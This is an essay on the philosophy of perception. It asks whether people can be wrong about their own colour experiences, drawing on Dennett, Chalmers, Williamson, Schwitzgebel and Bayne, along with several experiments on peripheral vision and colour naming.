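Most people would say that their whole visual field is in colour. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), Dennett suggests testing this with a mirror and a pack of cards. The reader stares into their own eyes in the mirror, takes a card without looking at it, and holds it at arm's length just out of sight, with its face towards them. They wiggle the card and move it slowly inwards. At first they see something moving, but can't tell whether the card is red or black. By the time they can identify it, the card is almost straight in front of them.

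Jack, a blogger, describes trying this in *I lost my faith in introspection* (2026). The first card looked obviously black, but when he glanced down it was red. He was less sure about the second, which seemed red but was black. After more trials he could find a position where he saw the card moving, and even saw the marks on it, but the marks looked neither red nor black. The rest of his visual field still seemed to be in full colour, though he now had reason to doubt it.

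The demonstration makes peripheral vision seem worse than it is. The marks on a playing card are about a centimetre across, or about one degree of visual angle at arm's length, and they lie on a white background. People can recognise the colour of a large patch much further out, so a card painted red all over would be much easier to identify. The cells that dominate the outer part of the retina also respond very weakly to red light, so red marks there may look as dark as black ones. This might explain why a reader who tried the test twice, with one card of each colour, saw both as black until they were close to the centre.

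People also overestimate how much colour they are seeing in ordinary scenes. In a 2020 experiment, Michael Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson had people explore realistic surroundings in a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes. The display gradually removed colour from everywhere except the area where they were looking. Almost a third of the observers did not notice the loss of colour even when less than 5 per cent of the display was in colour.

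One explanation is that the edges of these people's visual fields looked grey after the change, and they failed to notice the difference, as people fail to notice other gradual changes. Another is that the edges went on looking coloured because the brain filled them in from what the person had just seen, so these people were wrong only about the display. A third is that the edges never looked coloured in any definite way, so removing the colour made almost no difference to their experience. If the third explanation is right, people are wrong in everyday life when they say they see the whole scene in colour.

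Whether that would be a mistake in registering an experience depends on how people arrive at the belief. They find colour wherever they look, so they may infer that it was there before they looked, much as someone might conclude that a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door. Jack's report about the card seems much better. When he attended to the card and judged that its marks looked neither red nor black, he correctly described a limit of his vision.

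### Radically deceptive experiences

In a second essay, *Qualia realists*, Jack calls such cases radically deceptive experiences, which incline someone to believe something false about the experience itself. An ordinary deceptive experience inclines someone to believe something false about the world. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In a radical version of the illusion, the person would be convinced that one line looked longer to them when it did not.

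Jack illustrates this with an imaginary patient who has no working cones, the cells in the eye that distinguish colours. The patient insists on seeing in full colour. They name the colours of grass, bananas and the sky correctly, but do no better than chance with an unfamiliar coat or marble, and give a different answer when they see it again. They aren't lying. Jack describes three possibilities:

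- The patient's experience is in shades of grey, and the patient wrongly believes that it is coloured.
- The experience is coloured, but the colours of unfamiliar things are more or less random. The patient is right about the experience and wrong about the things.
- The patient has some other felt quality, such as a kind of texture, and takes it to be what other people mean by colour.

Only the grey experience would be radically deceptive, but Jack argues that the patient could not tell by introspection which of the three experiences they were having. This is a problem for philosophers who think that people know the felt qualities of their experience directly.

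An experimenter might make some progress by leaving several unfamiliar swatches in view and repeatedly asking the patient what colour each one is. The answers should stay the same while nothing moves if the swatches really look coloured to the patient, but they might change from one minute to the next if the patient is only making up names. Stable answers would not settle the matter, though, since a false belief can also be stable.

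Jack treats the playing card in the same way. The edge of his visual field may lack colour although it seems to him to have it, it may have colour that he can't report accurately, or it may have colour that disappears when he tries to name it. He thinks that introspection does badly in all three cases, and that this makes illusionism more plausible. In the earlier essay he had found it absurd that an experience could be red and yet seem black to the person having it. He compared this to a threat to inflict terrible pain that the victim would not notice.

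One commenter on the essay replied that all the examples are mistaken judgements about an experience, and that an experience is missing in none of them. On this view, Jack expected his peripheral vision to be as detailed as the centre, and learned that it is not, partly by noticing through introspection that the card looked indeterminate. The commenter added that Jack's argument assumes that experiences have felt qualities, because people would otherwise have nothing to misreport.

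That last point is weaker than the others. An illusionist can assume for the sake of argument that felt qualities exist, in order to show that introspection would be an unreliable guide to them. The illusionist can also say that people are misreporting a brain state that has no felt qualities.

Another commenter argued that people who believe in felt qualities never claimed that we know which concept to apply to those qualities. To judge that an experience is one of seeing red, a person has to group it with other experiences they have learned to call red, and they can make mistakes in doing so, as in any other classification. The imaginary patient may have grey experiences and have learned to associate them with colour words. The patient would then have misclassified an experience, but could still be right in judging that it is "like this".

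The reply works if the patient means by "coloured" only whatever they have when they look at grass. It is less plausible for someone who could see colours until last week, because that person remembers what coloured experience is like. If their experience turned grey overnight and they did not notice, they would be wrong about much more than the meaning of a word. But they would still be comparing the present with a remembered past, as someone who wakes to red grass must.

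Jack also cites a story that Mandik told on a podcast. While on LSD, Mandik watched a German film and had an intense experience of understanding it, though he doesn't speak German and never asked himself what the characters were saying. Jack thinks this was not really an experience of understanding, since Mandik understood nothing. But a feeling of understanding can occur without understanding, much as a word can feel as if it is on the tip of one's tongue when one never knew it, so Mandik could have been right that he had the feeling.

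### The patient who misnamed colours

Jack's strongest example is a real case. In 1966 the neurologists Norman Geschwind and Michael Fusillo described a man who could no longer connect colours with their names. Jack quotes their report from Dennett's *Quining Qualia*. The man could not name a colour he saw or pick out a colour he heard named. But he could say which colour belonged to a named object, match colours to one another and to pictures of objects, and sort colours without mistakes.

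The man seemed unaware that anything was wrong. When someone asked him to name a colour, he always gave an answer, usually a false one, instead of saying he didn't know. Jack challenges people who believe in felt qualities to describe what the man experienced without supposing that he was wrong about it.

His sorting is good evidence that he saw colours normally. Someone with no colour experience would have had trouble with it, as MS did when arranging coloured chips in order of hue. The man made errors only when he had to name a colour he saw or pick out a colour from its name. The usual explanation is that damage had cut the connection between the brain's visual and speech areas, and that the speech areas produced a plausible word without any information about the colour.

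On this account, a green patch looked green to him, but he called it, say, red. He knew what "red" meant in one sense, since he could say that blood is red. His mistake therefore does not seem to be just a wrong word, like that of someone who has never learned what "charcoal" means. If he sincerely believed what he said about the green patch, he believed that it had the colour of blood.

To check whether he believed this, someone could have asked him, after he called the green patch red, to put it with a picture of either blood or grass. He could match colours to pictures of objects, so he would presumably have put it with the grass. That choice would have conflicted with what he had said. We could say that he had two conflicting beliefs, or that his words did not express a belief about how the patch looked, because its appearance had not influenced them.

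If the words did not express such a belief, Jack's challenge has an answer. The man had ordinary colour experiences and judged them correctly whenever he sorted or matched, but he talked about them without access to them. His real mistake was to think he could still name colours. A believer in felt qualities who gives this answer must accept that a fluent and sincere speaker can be a poor source of information about his own experience. The condition is also rare, so it is weak evidence of how often healthy people make such errors.

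### Rules for calling an apple red

Healthy people can also be unsure which experiences a colour word covers. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) showed 173 people line drawings of objects that were partly coloured and partly white. For each drawing, participants answered a question such as "What color is the apple in the image?" by choosing white, the colour used or a colour that did not appear. They also used a slider to say what percentage of an object has to be red, for example, before they would call it red. This question came before the drawings in half of the surveys and at the end in the rest.

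People who stated their rule first said, on average, that a new colour had to cover 60 per cent of an object before they would call the object by that colour, but in practice they began to do so at about 33 per cent. People who stated their rule at the end gave an average of 52 per cent, but in practice began at about 26 per cent. It made no difference whether the colour was usual for the object, as with a red ant, or unusual, as with a blue strawberry.

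Nemitz and colleagues think that people largely followed their own rules, although these figures suggest otherwise, and misjudged how much colour they were seeing. Earlier research found that people overestimate the share of a scene that a colour covers by 10 to 20 per cent. If someone's rule is to call an apple red when more than half of it is red, and a one-third-red apple looks more than half red to them, they are following the rule when they call it red.

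Overestimation could explain most of the gap, but not all of it, and only if it was as large as the earlier research allows. If people overestimated by 20 percentage points, an apple that was 33 per cent red would seem 53 per cent red, still short of 60, and one that was 26 per cent red would seem 46 per cent red, short of 52. The experiment did not measure overestimation directly, since the participants never estimated how much of a drawing was coloured.

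Nemitz and colleagues also report that more than 80 per cent of people's answers fitted the threshold the researchers calculated from those answers. This shows that people used colour words consistently, but not that they followed the rule they had stated. When half of an object was coloured, only about 30 per cent of the answers fitted that rule. The study also found that vision-language models, which are AI systems that answer questions about images, often broke their stated rules too, and more so when an object had a usual colour.

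The task tests how people use a word. The participants could all see which parts of the apple were red and which were white, and nobody asked them how either part looked. Someone who says that an apple has to be 60 per cent red, and then calls a one-third-red apple red, has described their own use of the word inaccurately. People make similar mistakes about grammar when they state a rule for their own language and then break it.

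## Whether a present experience can be registered without error

A defender of introspection can accept that people misjudge whether patches match, misremember colours and misapply colour words, and still claim that a narrower judgement is certain. Someone looking at an orange patch can attend to how it looks and judge only "it is like this now". This judgement, which is a case of registering, doesn't compare the patch with another or name its colour, so there seems to be nothing in it to get wrong.

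The defence has to explain why registering can't fail, because a judgement is usually a different thing from what it is about. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, separates the state of seeing a strawberry's redness, which feels a certain way to the person, from the person's awareness of that state and knowledge that it is reddish. If these are separate, it seems possible to have a greenish experience and judge it reddish. Philosophers who think registering is infallible mostly answer that the experience is part of the judgement, so the two are not separate in this case.

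### How an experience could guarantee a judgement

*The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (Chalmers, 2003) works this out most fully. A person can think of a colour quality as the one that orange things usually cause in people. They can also point to it inwardly as "this quality", which leaves open which quality it is. Chalmers argues for a third way, using Frank Jackson's example of Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black and white. When Mary first sees something red, she learns that *this* quality is such-and-such, where "such-and-such" captures how red looks. Chalmers calls her new concept a direct phenomenal concept. People form one by attending to a quality of their experience and making that quality part of the concept, so a different experience would have produced a different concept.

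In a direct phenomenal belief, a person attends to a quality of their experience, forms a concept from it, and in the same act of attention judges that the quality fits the concept. Chalmers grants that such a belief can't be false more or less by definition. His substantive claim is that people have such beliefs. He supports it by imagining an exact physical duplicate of Mary to whom red things look the way green things look to her. Both women might say "so that is what red is like", but they would learn different things. Since only their experiences differ, the experience must help to determine what each of them believes. This argument won't persuade anyone who finds such a duplicate inconceivable.

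Papineau notes that nearly all philosophers of consciousness now accept phenomenal concepts, whether or not they think experience is material. His own materialist version, from 2002, works like quotation. If I put the word "orange" in quotation marks to talk about it, the result can't refer to the wrong word because it contains the right one. Similarly, someone who judges "it is like this" uses the present experience as part of the thought about it. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (Mckilliam, 2025) quotes Papineau's conclusion that "there is no real room for me to be wrong".

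The two accounts differ in how much the judgement reveals. Chalmers thinks Mary gains a clear grasp of the quality. Morris, in *The Super Justification Argument for Phenomenal Transparency*, counts Papineau among the philosophers who think such concepts reveal little about the nature of what they pick out. On that view, the judgement "it is like this" can be guaranteed to be true even if the person doesn't know what "this" is.

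Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel (2007) reach a similar guarantee for beliefs in which someone suspends all assumptions about how other people would classify the experience, how they themselves would classify it on another day, and what usually causes it. These beliefs concern only how the experience appears at that moment, so a mistake about any of those other things can't make them false.

In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Gertler (2012) asks readers to pinch themselves gently, attend to the feeling, and judge it as cautiously as they can without giving up belief altogether. The aim is a judgement such as "this quality is present in me now", in which the way the experience seems to the person consists in the experience itself. If they succeed, the judgement is true. It is also justified by conscious states alone, which Gertler thinks makes it more secure than any judgement about the outside world.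 If I learn that a mad scientist may be causing my visual experiences, I lose my justification for believing that there is a table in front of me, but I can still trust my judgement that the experience is like this.

Gertler doesn't claim that people always succeed. Schwitzgebel had objected that "how it seems" can mean either what the experience is like or what the person is inclined to believe about it, and that such inclinations can be wrong. Gertler accepts this, and gives the example of a blindfolded student whose friends tell him they are about to cut his throat with a razor. When they touch his throat with an icicle, he cries out, apparently believing that he is in pain. Gertler's method is supposed to remove the influence of such expectations.

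Her evidence that it works is that, after taking care, she finds it nearly impossible to doubt that the pinch feels the way it seems to. But the student presumably had no doubts either, though he hadn't taken care and would probably have withdrawn the word "pain" if he had calmed down and attended to his throat. Still, expectations can influence people without their noticing, so a judgement that is hard to doubt may have been shaped by more than the experience itself.

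The student may also have registered his experience correctly. Chalmers discusses someone who expects a burn and takes a cold sensation for a hot one. In his view, this person can form a true belief that the sensation is like this, and go wrong only in putting it under the old concept "hot". The student would then have made an error of classifying. (He may also have cried out from fear, or the threat may have made him feel pain for a moment.)

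### When attention picks out no single quality

Chalmers describes one way that registering an experience can go wrong. In his example, Nancy looks at a square and tries to single out the exact shade of red she is experiencing. She hasn't noticed that the left half looks slightly different from the right. Her phrase "this quality" can't refer to one of the two shades rather than the other, so it refers to neither. Perhaps she forms a concept of a shade in between, which is not part of her experience.

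Nancy's case is consistent with Chalmers's thesis, because she has not formed a direct phenomenal belief, although it seems to her that she has. Chalmers accepts that people can be mistaken about whether they have formed a belief of this kind, and he recognises the problem this creates. Every true mathematical belief is also incapable of being false, but this doesn't help someone who can't tell which of their mathematical beliefs are true.

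Cases like Nancy's may be common, because surfaces rarely look perfectly even. A uniform grey strip can look darker along one edge than the other, and a white wall is usually brighter near the window. Nancy would be less likely to be wrong if she aimed at something less exact, such as the general reddish look that both halves share. Chalmers allows that people can attend to a quality more or less specifically. The drawback is that her judgement would then fit more shades.

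An experience can also change while the person is judging it. Chalmers suggests that a direct phenomenal concept contains something like a slot, and that the quality currently filling it fixes the content. If a patch turns quickly from orange to yellow, the content of "like this" changes at the same time. This seems right for a thought that lasts as long as the experience does. But if the thought takes half a second to form and the orange is visible for only a tenth of a second, the person must be thinking either about the yellow or about a memory of the orange. A judgement about a remembered look doesn't have the guarantee, although Chalmers thinks a vivid memory may preserve the concept for a few moments.

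### Whether "it is like this" is informative

Suppose someone sees an orange patch, then a yellow one, then a blue one, and each time thinks "it is like this". They would be right whatever the colours were. Critics object that such a judgement excludes no shade, so the person learns nothing from it. It seems no more informative than "I am here". Schwitzgebel adds that judgements that make themselves true are banal. Anyone who says "I am speaking" is right, but that doesn't show special insight into their own speech.

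Chalmers replies that the beliefs differ even though the words are the same. "I am here" is true of almost anyone in almost any circumstances, but the belief a person forms while looking at the orange patch would be false of someone having a blue experience. That person avoids error only by forming a different belief.

If several envelopes each contain a paint swatch and all carry the label "the colour in this envelope", every label is correct, whatever the colours inside. Critics treat a judgement about present experience as if it were only the label, whereas Chalmers thinks it includes the swatch.

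This answers the charge that the judgement has no content, but people can do very little with the content. To find out whether "like this" excludes the patch on the left, the viewer has to compare the two patches, and may get the comparison wrong. To tell anyone else how the patch looks, the viewer has to classify it. By the next day the viewer has lost the direct concept, and whatever replaces it is usually coarser. People can, however, form wishes without further judgements. Someone who attends to a pain can want it to stop, and someone enjoying a sunset can want more experiences like this.

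Chalmers's account also explains why Dennett is wrong to compare such judgements to a man who lays his hand on his head to prove that he knows his height. The man's "I am this tall" leaves open whether he is short or tall, because his height is not part of his thought. If he looked in a distorting mirror, his idea of his height would follow the reflection rather than his body. But when someone thinks about an experience of orange, no further appearance could come between the quality and the thought.

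Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, develops the emptiness objection against Anna Giustina. Giustina thinks that people have a primitive kind of introspection without concepts or judgements, which is infallible, and that mistakes enter only when people apply concepts. Beghetto considers two meanings of "infallible" here. It could mean that errors are conceivable but never happen, as with a logician who is too expert to make mistakes. The experience and the introspection of it would then be separate things that might not match, and illusionists can suggest that they don't. Or it could mean that error makes no sense. But then, Beghetto argues, the introspection has no standard of correctness, so it is neither right nor wrong and can't be knowledge.

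The first half of this dilemma is a good reason not to use infallibility as an argument against illusionism. Chalmers's guarantee has the same limit, because it holds only if there is a felt quality for the concept to take up, which he assumes from the start.

The second half is less convincing. A thought can be certain to be true whenever someone thinks it and still be about something that might not have been so. "I exist" is true whenever anyone thinks it, but I might never have been born. Similarly, a viewer can't be wrong in judging that the orange patch is like this, but the patch might have been green, and the viewer's experience would then have been different.

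Giustina argues that someone who has tasted papaya knows something that a friend who hasn't tasted it does not. Beghetto answers that this difference makes sense only if introspection could have presented the taste incorrectly. But people can lack something even when there is no wrong way to have it, as someone who has never seen orange lacks the experience without being mistaken about it. The objection does show that registering involves no skill, since nobody can be better or worse at it except by attending more or less closely.

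### The speckled hen

Fantl and Howell use the speckled hen to show that people can be wrong about whether two experiences are the same, and the hen also raises a problem about a single experience. Roderick Chisholm published the example in 1942 as a problem for philosophers who claimed certainty about experience. In Gertler's version, the hen has 48 speckles on the side facing the viewer, and a viewer who guessed "48" at a glance would be lucky to be right.

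People shown a hen with three speckles give the right number at a glance. They can't do this with 48 speckles, though the number is just as much a part of the experience, so having the experience doesn't by itself explain what they know about it. Shiller, in *Hidden Qualia*, reviews several accounts of what else this knowledge requires. Ernest Sosa holds that people know what they judge through a reliable introspective process, and that introspection is reliable about three speckles but not about 48. Richard Feldman and Ted Poston object that reliability can be accidental. In a world where every hen had 48 speckles, someone who always guessed "48" would be reliable without knowing anything about their own experience.

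Feldman proposes that people must attend to the relevant feature of the experience. Someone can attend to the whole pattern, or to each speckle in turn, without attending to the fact that there are 48. To attend to that fact they would have to count, which means applying a general concept to the pattern, as they would in calling a patch orange. A wrong number is therefore an error of classification. Gertler's cautious viewer avoids this error by forming no belief about the number.

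But the hen also raises a question about what "it is like this" means when someone judges the look of a whole scene. If "this" takes in every detail, the viewer has a true belief about a 48-speckled look and can't say how it differs from a belief about a 47-speckled one. If "this" covers only what the viewer has noticed, such as a dense scatter of dark spots, the viewer understands the belief but it omits much of the experience. Neither belief is false. The first makes the emptiness objection harder to answer, because the viewer can't draw on most of what the belief supposedly contains. (Someone could also deny that the experience has a definite number of speckles, just as a dream may have no definite colours.)

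### A slow change from orange to yellow

Timothy Williamson's argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) casts doubt on even careful judgements about how things look. He calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are in it, and he argues that hardly any condition is luminous. His example is a person who feels freezing at dawn and hot by noon, but the argument works the same way for colour.

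Suppose a patch changes from orange to yellow over 1,000 moments, so gradually that the viewer can't see any difference from one moment to the next. Throughout, the viewer considers whether it looks orange.

1. At moment 0 the patch looks orange to the viewer.
2. At moment 1,000 it doesn't look orange to the viewer.
3. Whenever the patch looks orange to the viewer, the viewer knows that it does.
4. If the viewer knows at one moment that the patch looks orange, it still looks orange at the next moment.

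By the first and third premises, the viewer knows at moment 0 that the patch looks orange. By the fourth, it looks orange at moment 1. The viewer then knows that too, so it looks orange at moment 2. After 1,000 such steps, the patch looks orange at moment 1,000, which contradicts the second premise. The first two premises describe the case, so the third or the fourth must be false. Williamson rejects the third.

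He defends the fourth by arguing that people know something only if they aren't about to be wrong about it on nearly the same basis. Suppose the viewer's confidence that the patch looks orange falls evenly from 100 per cent to zero, and the patch stops looking orange at moment 400. The viewer is right at moment 399, with 60.1 per cent confidence, and wrong at moment 400, with 60 per cent. The two states are so alike that the viewer seems to be right at moment 399 partly by luck, so the viewer doesn't know then that the patch looks orange.

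This resembles the paradox about a row of patches, which assumes that anything that matches something red must look red too. That principle would rule out any change in how the patches look, whereas Williamson's fourth premise allows a patch's look to change between moments 399 and 400, as long as the viewer doesn't know at moment 399 that the patch still looks orange.

If the argument succeeds, it shows that attention is not always enough for knowledge, but it does not show that introspection is unreliable. Suppose that knowledge requires the belief to stay true for the next 20 moments. The viewer would then lack knowledge at 20 of the 400 moments when the patch looks orange, or 5 per cent of them, but could still give the right answer every time.

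Brian Weatherson (2004) and Selim Berker (2008) reply that the argument treats the look and the belief about it as separate things that merely tend to go together. The look might instead depend on the belief. Suppose that a patch looks orange to someone partly because they are more than 60 per cent confident that it does, and that this level of confidence also counts as believing it. The look and the belief then disappear together at moment 400, so there is no false belief nearby to undermine the true one at moment 399. Williamson could answer that the viewer at moment 400 is still 60 per cent confident of something false, and that this is already a fault. But being that unsure about a borderline case doesn't seem to be a fault.

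This reply is a problem for many defenders of introspection, because it makes the way a patch looks depend on what the person thinks about it. The patch would look orange only to viewers who had some opinion about the matter, which is hard to believe of a baby or a bee. Papineau's model of vision could support a less demanding version of the reply. If the visual system sorts surfaces into a limited number of categories, the patch might switch from orange to yellow at a particular moment. The viewer's confidence might then also drop sharply at that moment, instead of falling evenly.

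Chalmers holds instead that the content of the belief depends on the experience. He wasn't answering Williamson, but his account protects the judgement "it is like this" from Williamson's argument. The viewer makes this judgement at moment 399 and again at moment 400, but its content changes slightly because the look of the patch has changed slightly. Both judgements are true. The account doesn't protect the judgement that the patch looks orange, because "orange" keeps the same meaning while the look changes. If the viewer applied the concept formed at moment 0 to the look at moment 400, that judgement could also be false, but it would be a comparison with a remembered look.

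### Four judgements in order

The fallback claim that people can at least register a present experience without error assumes that they add something each time they go on to compare or classify it. The table shows what they add when looking at an orange patch.

| Judgement | Example | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering | "It is like this" | Attention to one present experience | Attention may pick out no single quality |
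| Comparing within one view | "It looks redder than that one" | A second experience and a judgement of how they are related | Noise may hide a small difference, or the viewer may compare the paint |
| Classifying | "It looks orange" | A general concept learned earlier | The viewer may expect something else, misjudge the limits of the concept or use the wrong word |
| Comparing across time | "It looks redder than it did yesterday" | A memory of one particular look | The memory may fade or drift, or may have been too vague from the start |

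The guarantee that a person registers an experience correctly does not extend to comparing two experiences. Chalmers describes someone who attends to two different qualities and wrongly takes them to be the same. This person can still register both correctly, because each experience is part of the judgement about it, but neither experience guarantees a judgement about how the two are related. However, if a viewer can detect a difference between adjacent patches directly, judging that the pair looks "like this" may itself be a case of registering.

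Philip Goff holds that many judgements about one's present experience are about as secure as 1 + 1 = 2. He gives the example of a painting with a red splodge beside an orange one. Even if the painting is a hallucination, he finds it hard to doubt that what it is like to see one splodge is similar to what it is like to see the other. Morris replies that comparisons between experiences have no special security.

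Morris accepts that people are especially secure in judging "I am having that kind of experience", and thinks Papineau's account explains why. But Morris does not think they are as secure in judging how alike two experiences are. For example, Morris is more confident that there is a beer bottle on the table than about whether a dull headache is more like an itch in the armpit or a sharp pain in the toe. Comparing experiences in a single respect, such as intensity, is a little easier. Morris thinks people are usually reliable about that, but no more reliable than they are about ordinary objects in front of them.

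Goff could say that he chose an easy comparison and Morris chose hard ones. Colours provide both. Nearly everyone will agree that red looks more like orange than like green, but it is much harder to say whether a pale orange looks more like a vivid orange or a pale pink. The easy cases show that some comparisons are very secure, but they don't guarantee that comparisons in general are, which is what Goff needs for his larger claim that introspection reveals the nature of experience.

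The table orders judgements by what each requires, which does not always match how often people get them wrong. People are much less likely to be mistaken when they call a ripe tomato red than when they try to say which of two neighbouring chips in a matching chain is darker. But classifying requires something that comparing does not. Geschwind and Fusillo's patient, who misnamed colours but sorted them perfectly, had lost part of what classifying requires but could still compare. Comparing across time comes last because people often lose track of an exact shade within seconds, whereas they can use a concept such as "orange" for decades.

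People can make further mistakes when they report any of these judgements. Mckilliam separates errors of communication from errors about the experience. Some communication errors are random, such as pressing the wrong button, and experimenters can largely remove their effect by averaging many trials. Others are systematic, and averaging doesn't correct them. For example, one person may use "a brief glimpse" for what another calls no experience at all.

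Mckilliam also lists conditions under which people may be wrong about the experience itself. The experience may lie outside their attention or be unstable, as mental images often are. It may also stop when they attend to it, like an athlete's absorption during a game. Registering an experience depends on attention, so these conditions affect it too. A person can hardly judge that the colour at the edge of their vision is "like this" if they can't attend to it without moving their eyes, or if it changes whenever they try.

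### Experience that nobody can register

Even if people never register an experience wrongly, they may fail to register some of their experiences. Chalmers accepts this and thinks people attend to few of their experiences closely enough to form direct phenomenal beliefs about them. Shiller goes further and argues that we probably have hidden qualia, felt qualities that introspection could never lead us to form beliefs about. Shiller assumes that felt qualities exist and do not depend on what anyone believes about them.

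Shiller argues that hidden experiences are possible, starting from experiences that are only hard to notice. During an absorbing lecture, someone may hear the hum of the air conditioning without having any belief about it. The hum could be harder and harder to notice, and Shiller sees no reason why it would at some point have to drop out of the person's experience. Shiller also argues that if a fish has experiences but can't form beliefs about them, all its experiences are hidden.

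To show that people actually have hidden qualia, Shiller argues that introspection evolved under the same pressures as eyesight, and so probably detects only what was useful to detect. Shiller then lists five places where undetected qualities might occur:

- The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains most of the brain's neurons and processes sensory information, but has few connections to the areas that form beliefs.
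- The two halves of the brain process much of the same information, so each may produce its own copy of an experience.
- Neurons sometimes fire at random, which may produce something like the crackle of a radio.
- The brain stays active in deep sleep.
- Some qualities may be present all the time, so that nobody notices them.

Each of the five is uncertain, but Shiller argues that it is fairly likely that at least one is real. If each had a 20 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. They are probably not independent, though, since all five require that a quality can be part of someone's experience when the person has no access to it. Suppose this requirement has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each of the five has a 40 per cent chance if it is. Each then still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance of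 at least one falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 46 per cent.

Introspection can't settle whether experience has hidden qualities, because direct phenomenal beliefs only affirm that a quality is present. Nobody can attend to the absence of a quality and build it into a concept. Shiller gives the example of a figure made of dots in different shades of grey. A viewer may have no experience of a certain shade, and may believe this, but isn't justified in believing it until they have looked through the dots. If the qualities were hidden, the viewer couldn't look through them.

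One could object that an experience in the cerebellum, if there is one, might belong to the cerebellum and not to the person, much as another person's experiences belong to them. Shiller holds that hidden qualia contribute to what it is like to be us, but it is unclear what makes them ours if they have no effect on what we think, notice or remember. This doubt is weaker for a quality that comes close to our notice. If the colours at the edge of vision include a tint that nobody can ever attend to, it lies in the same visual field as the colours that people do register. Someone who looks at a patch in the centre and judges "it is like this" would be right about the patch, but wrong to judge that their visual experience contained nothing else.

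## From particular errors to general doubt about experience

Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people can hardly go wrong about a bright colour straight in front of them, but usually make large mistakes about most other features of their current experience, even when they are calm and attentive. Illusionists go further and deny that experience has felt qualities at all. Errors like those people make about colour give both views some support, but not nearly enough to establish either.

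### The case against introspection

Philosophers who reject infallibility usually concede only small or unusual mistakes, such as those about fine details, those made under stress, or those caused by a brain surgeon in a thought experiment. Schwitzgebel is concerned with mistakes about basic features of experience. He also counts introspection as unreliable when it leaves people baffled, just as a secretary can be unreliable by doing the work badly or by not doing it.

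One of Schwitzgebel's examples is emotion. Is joy always the same kind of feeling, or is it sometimes in the head and sometimes in the gut? Most people can't answer this as easily as they can say how many wheels a car has. When his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes, he reflects, sincerely denies it, and is usually wrong, because she reads his face better than he introspects. He doesn't think the problem is just a lack of words, as it would be for someone who knew exactly what shade of tangerine their car was but couldn't describe it.

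Another example is how much of a scene looks clear. People who are asked how much of a desk looks sharp at any one moment tend to describe a wide area, perhaps 30 degrees across or more. But the eye detects shape and colour precisely only within one or two degrees, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. This doesn't settle what people experience, because the brain might fill in the rest. So Schwitzgebel asks people to let their eyes wander over a book cover while attending to the parts they are not looking at. Most conclude that the clear area is tiny and constantly moving, and that their first answer was wrong.

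If both answers are about the same thing, introspection has failed, because either the second answer is right and people began with a large mistake about a present experience, or it is wrong and careful reflection led them into one. But according to Ramm (2016), in *Dimensions of Reliability in Phenomenal Judgment*, the first answer may describe vision over several glances, during which the whole desk does look clear, and the second may describe a single glance.

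Schwitzgebel's third example is thought. In 2002 a group of philosophers spent a week of a seminar in Santa Cruz discussing whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond mental images and inner speech. At the end, 17 voted that it does and 8 that it doesn't. As Schwitzgebel remembers it, only he and one other person said they didn't know.

Schwitzgebel grants that it is hard to imagine being wrong about the redness of a nearby red object in good light, but he doesn't regard even this judgement as absolutely certain. People accept absurdities in dreams, such as that a seal is their sister, so a dreamer might judge that they are experiencing red while having no colour experience at all. He thinks the judgement about red is as secure as the judgement that there is paper in one's hands, which is about as secure as anyone could reasonably want.

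Schwitzgebel also suspects that people often infer what an experience is like from what they know about the object. Someone who knows that a wall is evenly red may conclude that it looks evenly red. This could explain why Nancy, in Chalmers's example, fails to notice that the two halves of a red square look slightly different to her. Schwitzgebel thinks people remain confident about their own experience because nobody corrects them about it.

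### Easy questions and hard ones

Schwitzgebel concludes from his examples, and similar ones about hearing and mental images, that introspection is untrustworthy in general. He says that anyone who generalises only from vivid pains and bright colours "rigs the game". Bayne (2015), in *Introspective Insecurity*, replies that generalising only from the hard cases also biases the conclusion.

Suppose people are right 95 per cent of the time on easy questions and 40 per cent on hard ones. They would be right about 90 per cent of the time in a sample of 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, but only about 46 per cent of the time if those numbers were reversed. The right mix depends on the purpose. A sample meant to show how often people are right in ordinary life should consist mostly of everyday questions, since people notice that a banana still looks green far more often than they ask where joy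 is located. But a scientist who wants to know how experience is structured needs answers to the hard questions, so the lower figure matters more.

Bayne suggests that a judgement about experience is more secure when it goes with a judgement about the world. Someone who judges that they are having an experience of a red tomato is normally also ready to judge that there is a red tomato in front of them. Someone who merely imagines a tomato has no matching judgement about the world to support their judgement about what they are experiencing. Bayne calls judgements about experience scaffolded when they have this support and freestanding when they don't.

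This view fits many cases, but after-images are a difficulty for it. A person who stares at a red patch and then at a white wall sees a greenish blob, knows that nothing green is there, and still seems well placed to say what colour the blob looks. Knowledge of objects can also cause mistakes about experience, for example if people wrongly infer that a wall looks even because they know that the paint is even.

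Bayne also doubts that all the hard questions have definite answers. Someone who can't say whether they feel bored, anxious or irritated may have a mixture of feelings that the three words don't divide neatly. They would then be puzzled because the words fit badly, not because they are poorly aware of the feeling. Dreams would be hard to describe for the same reason if most things in them had no definite colour.

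Finally, Bayne distinguishes judgements that come from a single act of attention from general beliefs that people build up over time. One such general belief is that most of the visual field is sharp and colourful. Someone who tries Dennett's test with a playing card, and can't tell whether it is red or black, gives up this belief because of what they notice while attending to the card. The test therefore relies on the judgements people make at the time, and gives no reason to distrust them. Schwitzgebel's denial that he is angry, however, is a judgement of the first kind, because he makes it while attending to how he feels.

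### What a measure of reliability needs

To estimate how reliable a kind of judgement is, we need a sample of such judgements and an independent way to check which are true. A photometer can check judgements about the light coming from squares A and B in Adelson's picture. But neither a dial setting nor a brain scan can independently check judgements about how the squares look, because both ultimately depend on people's own judgements about looks.

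Disagreement can show that some judgements are false even when there is no independent standard to check them against. If thinking feels the same to everyone, and the philosophers in Santa Cruz all understood the question the same way, at least 8 of the 25 who voted were wrong. But Bayne suspects the dispute is largely verbal, because one side is willing to speak of what an experience "is like" in cases where the other is not.

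The assumption that people have similar experiences can also be false. For example, the dress probably looked white and gold to some people and blue and black to others.

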